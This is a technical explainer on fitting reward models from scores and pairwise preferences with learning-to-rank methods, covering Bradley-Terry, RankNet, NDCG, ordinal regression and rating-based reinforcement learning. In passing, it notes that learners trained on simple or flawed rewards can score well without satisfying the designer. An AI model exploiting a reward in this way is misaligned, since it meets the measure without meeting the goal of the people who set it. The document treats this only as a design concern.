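# Learning a reward function from scores and preferences with learning-to-rank algorithms

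## What a reward oracle is, and why it is learned from scores and preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high rewards more likely. This works well when the reward is easy to specify, as with the score in a video game. For many tasks, nobody can specify it. For example, no formula separates a good summary of a news story from a poor one, although most readers can tell them apart. A common solution is to collect judgements on a sample of outputs, either numeric scores or statements that one output is better than another, and fit a function that reproduces those judgements. The fitted function then supplies the reward. Learning-to-rank algorithms, which computer scientists first developed to order search engine results, fit this function. Developers of large language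 models now train their reward models with the same kind of algorithm.

Suppose a program must summarise a set of news articles about one event in at most 100 words, by copying sentences from the articles. The articles are the input, x, and a finished summary is an output, y. At each step the program either adds a sentence to its draft or stops. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available choice. When the program stops, it receives its reward. *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) sets up the task this way for its system, RELIS. The phrase about learning a reward "oracle" from "weak supervisions" comes from that paper.

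Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy ends up with output y on input x, and r(y, x) for the reward of that output. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

Σ π(y|x) · r(y, x), summed over all permissible outputs y.

The best policy puts all its probability on the output or outputs with the highest reward, so r needs to be accurate, most of all about which outputs belong at the top. If r gives higher rewards to long sentences, the program will learn to copy them.

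In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query without knowing how the answers are produced. A reward oracle supplies true quality judgements, though "true" is partly a matter of convention. The oracle can be people who read the summaries or a metric that everyone has agreed to accept. The usual metric for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how many of the words and word sequences in human-written reference summaries also appear in the program's summary. Gao and colleagues used ROUGE as their oracle but acknowledged the criticism that it correlates poorly with human evaluations. A learned reward that matched such an oracle perfectly would have the same faults.

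### Why training cannot simply call the oracle

People acting as the oracle can't give a reward every time the program finishes a summary, because the program produces too many. One of the collections of news articles on which Gao and colleagues tested RELIS has 378 sentences per topic on average, which gives about 60 billion ways to choose the sentences for a five-sentence summary. A reinforcement learner tries only a tiny fraction of these, but that is still far more than anyone will read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with game-playing programs and simulated robots. Such learners need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and according to the paper, the amount of human feedback must be cut by several orders of magnitude.

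A metric such as ROUGE is fast, but it needs a human-written reference summary for each input. Research collections can supply these, but new articles that still need summarising don't have them. ROUGE also gives no score until the summary is complete, so the learner gets no feedback on individual sentence choices. Gao and colleagues give this delay as one reason why summarisers trained on ROUGE converge slowly.

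Earlier summarisation systems used hand-written reward formulas that need no reference, for instance ones that reward coverage of the main topics and penalise repetition. According to Gao and colleagues, one such formula has to suit every input, and the systems that relied on these formulas performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues warn more generally that a simple hand-designed reward often produces behaviour that scores well on the formula without satisfying the person who wrote it.

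Learning a reward function avoids constant querying because the oracle is needed only for a limited sample of outputs. The fitted function then returns a number for any input and output, without a reader or a reference summary. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment (about 0.1%, according to the conference abstract), and the fitted function supplied the reward for the rest.

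However, the policy now learns from an imitation of the oracle, and the imitation can be wrong about outputs that nobody has judged.

### Demonstrations, scores and preferences

People can tell a learner what they want in three main ways. A demonstration is an expert's output or sequence of actions, offered as an example of good behaviour. A numeric score is a rating of one output, such as 7 out of 10. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one output is better than another.

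Scores and preferences are weak supervision because they judge existing outputs without showing what the best output would be. If an annotator prefers the shorter of two bad summaries, the learner finds out something about bad summaries but has still not seen a good one. Elsewhere in machine learning, "weak supervision" often refers to noisy or cheaply produced labels. Here, the term applies even to a careful expert's preference between two summaries, which may be perfectly reliable.

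Scores and preferences are weaker evidence than demonstrations, but they are often used because no demonstrations exist. RELIS was inspired by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, but Gao and colleagues judged that experts who could demonstrate optimal sequences of choices were hardly available in summarisation. Human-written reference summaries are not a very good substitute, because their writers composed sentences freely and the program can only copy existing ones. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person can recognise the movement they want from it without being able to perform that movement themselves. They used about an hour of comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

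To give scores, an annotator must keep a steady scale from one output to the next, so that a 7 in the morning means the same as a 7 in the afternoon. A preference requires no scale, but it doesn't show how much better the winner was. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

### From search results to rewards

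From either kind of label, the learner has to produce a function that also scores outputs nobody has judged. Web search engines had faced almost the same problem. *A Short Introduction to Learning to Rank* (Li, 2011) describes a search engine as using a ranking model f(q, d), which takes a query q and a document d and returns a number. The engine scores the candidate documents, sorts them by score, and shows the top of the list. For a long time engineers built f by hand from the words that the query and document share, with a few parameters to tune. This became harder to sustain as the web added many other signals of relevance, such as the text of links pointing to a page. Search logs also held a large record of what users had clicked on, so fitting f to data became the natural choice.

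The data usually came from human judges. Li describes a five-level scale (perfect, excellent, good, fair, bad) that judges use to grade a document for a given query. For the query "Microsoft", the company's home page is perfect and its Wikipedia page is excellent. The grades make sense only within one query, so documents retrieved for different queries can't be meaningfully compared.

Learning to rank means fitting a scoring function so that sorting by its scores reproduces a given order. When the method is used to learn a reward, the input replaces the query, the output replaces the document, and the scoring function f(q, d) becomes the learned reward. Gao and colleagues require that the learned function give y₁ a higher value than y₂ on input x exactly when y₁ ranks higher in the learned ranking for x. Just as documents are ranked only against others for the same query, a summary of one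 story is compared only with other summaries of that story. Unlike a search engine, which can discard the scores after sorting the list, a reinforcement learner may use the numbers themselves.

Why not train the scoring function directly on the quality of the sorted list? The obstacle is the sort. Neural networks learn from small changes, by checking whether a slight adjustment makes the result slightly better. But a slight change in the scores usually leaves the order untouched, and then at some point two items suddenly trade places. As Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, notes, the standard measures of ranking quality are therefore flat or discontinuous everywhere when one views them as functions of the scores. Researchers minimise a smoother substitute instead, and the choice of substitute gives the field its three families:

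- **Pointwise** methods take one item at a time and try to predict its score or grade.
- **Pairwise** methods take two items for the same query and try to put them in the right order.
- **Listwise** methods take all the items for a query together and judge the whole list.

The pairwise family has the closest ties to rewards. Its statistics go back at least to 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model that gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their strengths. The chance follows the S-shaped logistic function, so items of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning, and a much stronger item is almost certain to win. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. RankNet, a search-ranking method that Burges and others published in 2005, passes the difference between two documents' scores through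 the same curve. Burges points out that RankNet doesn't need graded documents and can learn from pairwise preferences alone, even inconsistent ones in which a judge has put the first document above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

Work on preferences in reinforcement learning developed separately. From about 2011, several groups trained programs on human ratings or rankings of behaviour, at first on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks to learn rewards for Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The closest earlier work had dealt with small discrete tasks, or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, treating the total reward over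 a clip as the clip's strength, and trained the policy on the fitted reward while they continued to collect comparisons.

RELIS followed in 2019 and made the link to learning to rank explicit. Gao and colleagues cite Li's introduction, adopt the division into pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods, and fit a summary-scoring function from scores and from preferences. Work on language models was moving in the same direction. To build a reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, credits this design to Ziegler and colleagues (2019). *ToolRM* (2025), which applies such models to programs that call software tools, describes how developers collect pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the better one, then fit the numbers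 with the Bradley-Terry model.

Work on reward models still uses the vocabulary of learning to rank. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that scores an instruction and a response, and adds that the aim is sometimes to rank several candidate responses. This is nearly the same as Li's f(q, d), with the instruction as the query and the response as the document. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that researchers often convert numeric scores into pairs before training, a practice that would have been familiar in web search. Experimental results are mixed on whether this helps.

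### How to tell whether a learned ranking is any good

Three measures of agreement with the oracle are common in this literature, and they can give conflicting results for the same ranking. For example, suppose the oracle ranks five outputs A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the same order as the oracle does. Five outputs make ten pairs, and random guessing gets about half of them right.

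Spearman correlation looks at how far each output has moved. If d is the difference between an output's position in the two rankings and n is the number of outputs, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings come out near 0.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from web search and gives more weight to the top of the list. In Li's form, an item of grade g has a gain of 2^g − 1, which is multiplied by a discount that shrinks with the item's position in the learned ranking, 1 / log₂(1 + position). NDCG is the sum of these products divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. With grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A to E, the gains are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The discounts for the five positions are roughly 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, so the sum for a perfect ranking is 21.35.

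| Learned order | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (perfect) | 10 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| B A C D E (top two swapped) | 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.862 |
| A B C E D (bottom two swapped) | 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| E D C B A (reversed) | 0 in 10 | −1.0 | 0.513 |

Pairwise accuracy and Spearman correlation are the same for both swaps, because each swap gets one pair wrong and moves two outputs by one place. NDCG falls by about 0.14 for the swap at the top and by 0.002 for the swap at the bottom. The gap arises because the discount drops steeply between the first and second positions but hardly at all between the fourth and fifth, and because the gains of A and B are much further apart than those of D and E. Its size depends on the convention for converting grades to gains. If the gain were equal to the grade, NDCG would be 0.950 after the top swap and 0.994 after the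 bottom one, so the top swap would still count for more, but by a smaller margin.

The ranking in the last row is completely backwards but still scores 0.51, because even the worst order has some discounted gain. NDCG is therefore not a percentage of correct answers.

Emphasising the top of the ranking makes sense for a reward. If the learned reward swaps the top two outputs, a policy that maximises it will produce B, the second-best output. If it swaps only the bottom two, D and E, the policy will still produce A. Burges gives an example from search, where pages are either relevant or not. Moving a relevant page from the top of the list down three places, and another relevant page up five places, cuts the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 13 to 11. Pairwise accuracy improves, but the user now finds an irrelevant page at the top. Gao and colleagues therefore report both the Spearman correlation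 and the NDCG of the top 1% of summaries for their learned reward.

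## Learning a reward from numeric scores

Pointwise learning to rank turns numeric scores into a reward in four steps:

1. For each training input, sample some outputs. Gao and colleagues drew 3,000 summaries for each set of news articles, picking sentences at random until they reached the length limit. Drawing more than that slowed training without significantly improving the learned ranking.
2. Get a score for each output from the oracle. For RELIS this was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, plus twice ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences. The doubling keeps the two in balance, because ROUGE-2 scores for the best summaries are usually about half as large.
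3. Fit the reward so that its predictions come close to the scores.
4. Use the fitted function to score outputs that nobody has judged, including outputs for new inputs.

Write s(y, x) for the oracle's score of output y on input x, and r(y, x) for the learned reward. With M scored outputs in total, the usual loss in step 3 is the mean squared error:

L = (1/M) Σ (s(y, x) − r(y, x))², summed over all the scored outputs.

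An error of 2 points adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 1 point. If the same summary gets a 2 from one person and a 4 from another, the prediction with the lowest loss is their average, 3. In RELIS, r is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as how closely the summary's word frequencies match those of the articles, so fitting r means adjusting the weights. A neural network that reads the text can replace the weighted sum and be trained with the same loss.

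### Raw scores or ranks as the target

RELIS converts each output's ROUGE score to a rank and uses the rank as the target. Gao and colleagues define an output's rank as the number of candidates for the same input that are no better than it, counting the output itself. The best of 3,000 summaries gets a rank of 3,000 and the worst gets 1.

Suppose three summaries of a flood story score 0.30, 0.31 and 0.50, and three summaries of an election story score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Both sets have the ranks 1, 2, 3. The ranks omit the fact that every election summary scores higher than every flood summary, but this hardly matters because the reward only has to compare summaries of the same story. Omitting it can help, because when a reward is fitted to raw scores, the loss also penalises errors in predicting which stories are easy to summarise.

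More importantly, the ranks don't show how far the best flood summary is ahead of the other two. Suppose one policy always produces the middle summary, and another produces the worst half the time and the best half the time. The second policy is clearly better on raw scores, averaging 0.40 against 0.31, but both have an average rank of 2. Ranks also depend on the sample. The top-ranked summary out of 3,000 random ones may still be poor.

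*SumRecom* (Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak, 2024) applies much of the RELIS design to personalised summaries but fits the raw score, a weighted mix of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 minus a penalty for repetition. Its experiment is weak evidence for fitting raw scores because the learned reward's input features included ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which make up most of the score it was trained to predict.

### Raters who use the scale differently

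With human scores, unlike ROUGE, two people can agree about the quality of a translation and still give it different numbers, because one gives 4s and 5s freely while the other rarely goes above 3. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured how much this matters. Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They saw 200 of the translations twice, so the researchers could check how consistent each student's ratings were.

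The students' agreement was low, both with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23) and with themselves (0.40 on average). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

The standard correction is to standardise each rater's scores:

z = (rating − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation.

If a lenient rater's scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, their 5 becomes 1.33. If a strict rater's scores have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9, their 4 becomes 1.56, so the strict rater's 4 is now higher. In the translation study, standardising raised agreement between students from 0.23 to 0.28. Dropping the students who were least consistent with themselves helped much more, with an agreement of 0.51 among the eight who remained. Kreutzer and colleagues picked the cut-off after trying a range of them, so this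 figure is probably a little optimistic. Differences in how people use the scale seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

Standardising also assumes that every rater saw outputs of about the same quality. If one rater happened to get the worst translations, their low average reflects real quality, and standardising wrongly removes it.

Kreutzer and colleagues then averaged the standardised scores across raters, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a neural network with the squared-error loss. Averaging reduces random errors. With 16 raters whose errors are independent, the error of the average is about a quarter of one rater's. But averaging also hides real disagreement, because a translation that half the raters love and half hate gets the same middling target as one that everybody finds mediocre.

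The learned reward was not very accurate. Its Spearman correlation with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference was −0.22, where a perfect reward would come close to −1, because better translations need fewer edits. Even so, a translation system trained on it improved from 27.0 to 28.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Training directly on reference translations could have added up to about 7 points. To avoid overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the reward on 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts. About 80% of the training batches came from these, so the gain may not be due entirely to the human ratings.

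Collecting more ratings doesn't easily make up for careless rating. Kreutzer and colleagues began their study because an earlier project had learned nothing useful from 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that users of an e-commerce site gave to translated product titles. They suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

### When the steps between grades are unequal

Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even though a five-point scale only guarantees the order of the scores. Raters might see little difference between "very bad" and "bad" but reserve "very good" for something exceptional.

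Ordinal regression drops the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that a rater's impression of an output equals the learned reward r plus some random noise, and that the rater gives grade k when the impression falls between two thresholds, t₍k−1₎ and t₍k₎. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

P(grade = k) = logistic(t₍k₎ − r) − logistic(t₍k−1₎ − r),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the lowest threshold is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. Training adjusts the reward and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible. In other words, it minimises

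L = −Σ log P(the grade that the rater gave).

If five grades have thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, an output with a reward of 1 receives grades 1 to 5 with probabilities of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.20, 0.44 and 0.18. The loss is 0.82 if the rater gives a 4 and 2.00 if the rater gives a 2. Grade 4 covers twice as much of the reward scale as grade 3 in this example, but with real data the ratings would determine those widths.

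If all raters share one set of thresholds, differences between strict and lenient raters are again a problem. Each rater can have their own thresholds, but the learner then needs enough ratings from each person to fit them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to language-model rewards in a slightly different setting, where annotators grade comparisons between responses. It fits the thresholds jointly with the reward.

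### Ties, and errors that don't change the order

With only five grades, many outputs tie. If the grades are evenly spread, about a fifth of all pairs have the same grade. If half the outputs get a 4 and the rest are spread evenly over the other grades, the share rises to about 31%. Squared error pulls the rewards of all outputs graded 4 towards the same value, although some of them are surely better than others. Averaging several raters' grades breaks many of the ties, but turning the grades into ranks breaks none. For example, under the RELIS definition, outputs with grades 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 get ranks 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2.

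Squared error also penalises mistakes that have no effect on the ranking. Suppose the oracle scores summaries A, B and C out of 10, and compare two possible learned rewards:

| | A | B | C | Mean squared error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle score | 9 | 8 | 2 | | A, B, C |
| Reward 1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 2 | 0.24 | B, A, C |
| Reward 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4.67 | A, B, C |

Reward 1 has a far lower error than Reward 2, but it ranks the wrong summary highest. Reward 2 ranks the summaries correctly, even though its scores are all too low. A learner that minimises squared error would choose Reward 1, and a policy trained on it would produce summary B.

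Choosing B is a small mistake, because B is nearly as good as A. If no prediction is off by more than e, the output with the highest learned reward can be at most 2e worse than the true best. Reward 1 is off by at most 0.6, so its top output can be at most 1.2 points worse than the best, and it is actually 1 point worse. But training only keeps the average error small on the sampled outputs, so the error could be much larger on an unusual output that the policy finds later.

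### Rating classes for behaviour

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) learns a reward function from human ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A person watches a short clip of a simulated robot and gives it one of n ratings. The learned reward function assigns a number to each moment of the clip, and the sum of these numbers, with later moments discounted, is the clip's predicted return. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1.

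It then places boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, …, bₙ = 1 between the classes. If R is the rescaled return of a clip, the predicted probability of class i is proportional to

exp(−k (R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)).

The product in the exponent is negative when R lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how sharply the probability falls for classes farther from R. With five equal classes, k = 30 and a return of 0.5, the middle class gets a probability of 0.62, its neighbours 0.19 each, and the two extremes less than 0.01 each. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the classes the person chose.

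The method sets the boundaries between classes according to how often the rater uses each class. If a person calls 20 of 100 clips "bad", the method sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the returns of the 20th and 21st clips. A stricter rater who calls 50 clips bad gets a higher boundary. This corrects for strictness without standardising the scores, and it doesn't require equal steps between classes.

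White and colleagues first compared the method with learning from pairwise preferences, using simulated raters on two walking robots. On the two-legged Walker, ratings with five or six classes did better than preferences. On the four-legged Quadruped, ratings did better with two or three classes, and adding more made the results worse. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. No single number of classes was best, which makes it hard to choose one in advance.

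They also recruited 20 people without experience of the tasks, who spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences. Ratings performed as well as preferences or better, and participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. But each preference involves two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17.4. The study used only two rating classes, good and bad, so it did not test finer ratings. A matched comparison would need both kinds of label for the same outputs, which the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset provides for language models.

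White and colleagues acknowledge that the classes can be badly unbalanced, since a learner that keeps improving will produce few bad clips and one that fails will produce few good ones. They also point out that the method doesn't try to order clips within a class. Its loss pulls every clip in a class towards the midpoint between the class's boundaries. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prove that, as a result, the person's true reward function isn't guaranteed to minimise the loss.

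Their alternative, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and computes the mean squared error between these ranks and the class numbers. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. RELIS uses ranks only as targets, but R4 also converts its predictions to ranks, so the exact values of the returns no longer matter once the clips are in the right order. Since ordinary ranks jump when two items change places, R4 uses a smoothed version that changes gradually with the returns.

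In tests with simulated ratings, R4 led to faster learning or better final performance than the original method on all three robot tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate 100 clips each per task, using as many classes as they liked. The participants used anywhere from 4 to 12, and some classes contained only one clip. R4 still did significantly better on both tasks in the study. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that people never put a clip in the wrong class, but these raters often put clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward in different classes. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence than the theoretical guarantee that R4 can handle human ratings.

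Other follow-ups change the labels or how training uses them. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating both as a class to predict and as a number to match, on the assumption that people do some of both when they rate. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human rater with a model that can interpret images, and extends the method from walking to handling objects. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes also using the rated clips to guide the policy directly, by pushing it further away from behaviour with low ratings.

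### A distribution over quality grades

A reward model for a language model can also predict grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the reward model a prompt and a response, then takes the model's probability for each digit from 1 to 9 as the next word. These probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives a distribution over quality grades, and the reward is the mean of that distribution. A response equally likely to be a 3 or a 7 gets the same reward as a certain 5, but the spread of the distribution shows that its grade is uncertain.

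The basic version uses grades but needs no scores from annotators. It learns from pairs of responses labelled with the better one, by maximising the probability that a grade drawn for the better response is strictly higher than a grade drawn for the worse one. For example, if the better response is equally likely to be a 5 or a 7, and the worse one a 4 or a 6, then the 7 is always higher and the 5 is higher half the time, so the probability is 0.75. The objective depends only on the order of the grades, so it does not tie a grade of 7 to any particular level of quality.

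An optional second stage provides the anchor. Annotators label responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves the probability towards grades 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. This stage can train on a mix of pairs with and without these labels.

The researchers trained versions of the open Qwen2.5 language model on about 130,000 preference pairs and tested them on four benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better response. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2%, compared with 71.3% for the best earlier model in the comparison, GPT-4o from 2024. Those two models differ in much more than their loss, so a fairer estimate of what the distribution adds comes from changing only the loss. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss instead of the new one, results fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Using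 the most likely grade as the reward, instead of the average, cut performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because so many responses then tied.

The good, normal and bad labels had little effect on accuracy. With them, the 32-billion-parameter model improved on two benchmarks and got worse on the other two, and its average fell to 73.9%. The researchers attribute this to noisy labels, which came mostly from an AI annotator with light human correction. The labels did make the grades more meaningful. The gap between the model's confidence in its quality judgements and their accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2% on one benchmark, and responses that experts had picked as clearly good or bad moved towards the ends of the scale.

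In a separate test on role-playing conversations, the researchers trained models on a mix of role-play and general data and averaged four measures, including how often the top-scoring response was a good one. Using the grade distribution alone gave an average of 68.1%, compared with 67.9% for a Bradley-Terry model with an added margin. Adding the quality labels raised the average to 70.2%.

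## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences

To turn preferences into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, with each output's reward as its strength.

### From a choice to a loss

In its original form the model gives every item a positive strength u. The chance that the first item beats the second is its share of their combined strength:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂).

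Rewards can be negative, so let u = e^r, where r is the learned reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁ then gives

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = logistic(r₁ − r₂).

If two summaries have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the first summary should win about 69% of the time.

Training looks for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per pair. Write d for the winner's reward minus the loser's. The term for one pair is

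L = −log logistic(d) = log(1 + e^−d).

The loss for the two summaries is 0.371 if the rater chose the first and 1.171 if the rater chose the second.

If the model gave probability p to the rater's choice, the derivative of L is −(1 − p) with respect to the winner's reward and +(1 − p) with respect to the loser's. Training on each label therefore pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down with equal strength, which is equal to the probability the model gave to the option the rater rejected.

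| Winner's reward minus loser's | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Force on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have almost no further effect on training. A pair in the wrong order has a large effect, but the gradient with respect to the difference in rewards never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the order is. With squared error, the gradient keeps growing with the size of the error, so one mistaken label can distort the learned reward more.

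### The same loss in web search

RankNet uses this loss too. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, start from a target probability t that one document should rank above another. Their cost for a score difference d is

C = −t·d + log(1 + e^d).

When the first document should definitely rank higher, t is 1 and the loss becomes log(1 + e^d) − d = log(1 + e^−d), which is the Bradley-Terry loss.

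The general form also accepts targets between 0 and 1. If seven out of ten judges prefer the first document, t can be 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the first document's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For a tie, t is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Burges and colleagues tested on artificial data whether including ties helped, and found almost no difference. With the largest training set, the model ordered about 69% of test pairs correctly with or without ties.

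Burges later described a way to speed up training when a query has many documents. Instead of updating the network after every pair, the learner first adds up the gradients for each document's score from all its pairs, then updates the weights. Training time then grows almost in proportion to the number of documents per query, rather than almost with its square. The same method works for a reward model when raters have compared several responses to one prompt, because the model needs to score each response only once per update.

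### What the model assumes about raters

A chess player performs better on some days than on others, which explains why the weaker player sometimes wins. A summary doesn't have good and bad days, so the randomness must come from somewhere else. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions under which the model is correct:

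1. Every output has a fixed true utility for its input.
2. Each rater sees that utility plus a personal bias, and always chooses the output that looks better to them.
3. For a rater picked at random, the difference between the biases for two outputs follows the standard logistic distribution.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a random rater prefers the first output is exactly the logistic function of the first output's utility minus the second's. The third assumption holds if the individual biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on one side) with the same spread for every output. The same formula results if raters have no individual biases and the randomness lies in each comparison.

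If the bias difference follows a normal distribution instead, we get the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve. The two curves are similar in the middle. When both have the same standard deviation, a reward difference of 0.8 gives the first output a 69% chance of winning under Bradley-Terry and a 67% chance under Thurstone. They differ more in the tails. At a difference of 6, the worse output wins about 1 time in 400 under Bradley-Terry and about 1 time in 2,100 under Thurstone. A learner that uses Thurstone's model therefore reacts more strongly to a surprising label, which is a disadvantage if many surprising labels are mistakes. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic version became standard because it fitted data better and was mathematically convenient.

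Both versions assume that the noise has the same spread for every comparison, which is doubtful when some pairs are short factual answers and others are long essays. Neither version has a term for the order in which a rater reads the outputs, which may matter. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the later response may have left a stronger impression, or that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses.

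### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Preference data therefore cannot show whether an output is good in absolute terms. A reward of 1.2 might belong to an excellent summary or to the better of two terrible ones.

If raters compare only outputs for the same input, the learned reward can also be shifted by a different constant for each input. For example, adding 5 points to every flood summary but none to the election summaries wouldn't make any training pair less likely. The same flood summary would still rank best, but a threshold such as "reject anything below zero" has no fixed meaning across inputs.

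The scale of the rewards depends on how consistent the raters are. A reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the output with the higher reward, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the raters became less consistent while the outputs stayed the same, the fitted differences would shrink.

At the other extreme, if raters always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Burges and colleagues make this point about the original Bradley-Terry model, in which no strengths can reproduce a completely certain ranking of three items. In practice, training stops at a finite gap whose size depends partly on how long training ran and on any penalty for large weights.

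### Learning when each output appears in only one comparison

Sports leagues and public rankings of language models use Bradley-Terry with many matches per player. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with an average of over 26,000 per model. In theory, estimating the strengths of N players takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

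Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons. A typical dataset compares each response with only one other response, once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. If every response had its own independent reward, these comparisons would be useless, because training could make the loss arbitrarily small by raising every winner's reward and lowering every loser's, without learning anything about responses outside the dataset.

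The solution is to make the reward a function of the output's features, so that all comparisons share the same weights. Statisticians were doing this by 1973, when Springall modeled each player's strength as a weighted sum of known characteristics. Fitting this model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two players' characteristics.

Suppose, for example, that the reward for a summary is w₁ times its coverage of the main topics plus w₂ times its repetition, and both weights start at 0. A rater prefers a flood summary with coverage 0.8 and repetition 0.1 to one with coverage 0.5 and repetition 0.4. The model gives this choice a probability of 0.5, so the force is 0.5. Each weight's share is the force times its feature difference, which is 0.3 for coverage and −0.3 for repetition. A step of size 1 therefore changes the weights to 0.15 and −0.15.

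Suppose two election summaries that nobody has compared have coverage of 0.9 and 0.6, and both have repetition of 0.2. Their rewards are 0.105 and 0.06, so the function ranks the first higher. This ranking could be wrong, since a single label is weak evidence that coverage matters, but thousands of labels on different stories can all be used to fit the same two weights.

RELIS works this way with a longer list of features. Its 3,000 sampled summaries for each set of articles form about 4.5 million possible pairs, and Gao and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs for training. Drawing a million didn't improve performance in preliminary tests, while drawing only 10,000 made the learned ranking significantly worse. A reward model for a language model replaces the hand-chosen features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the prompt and the response.

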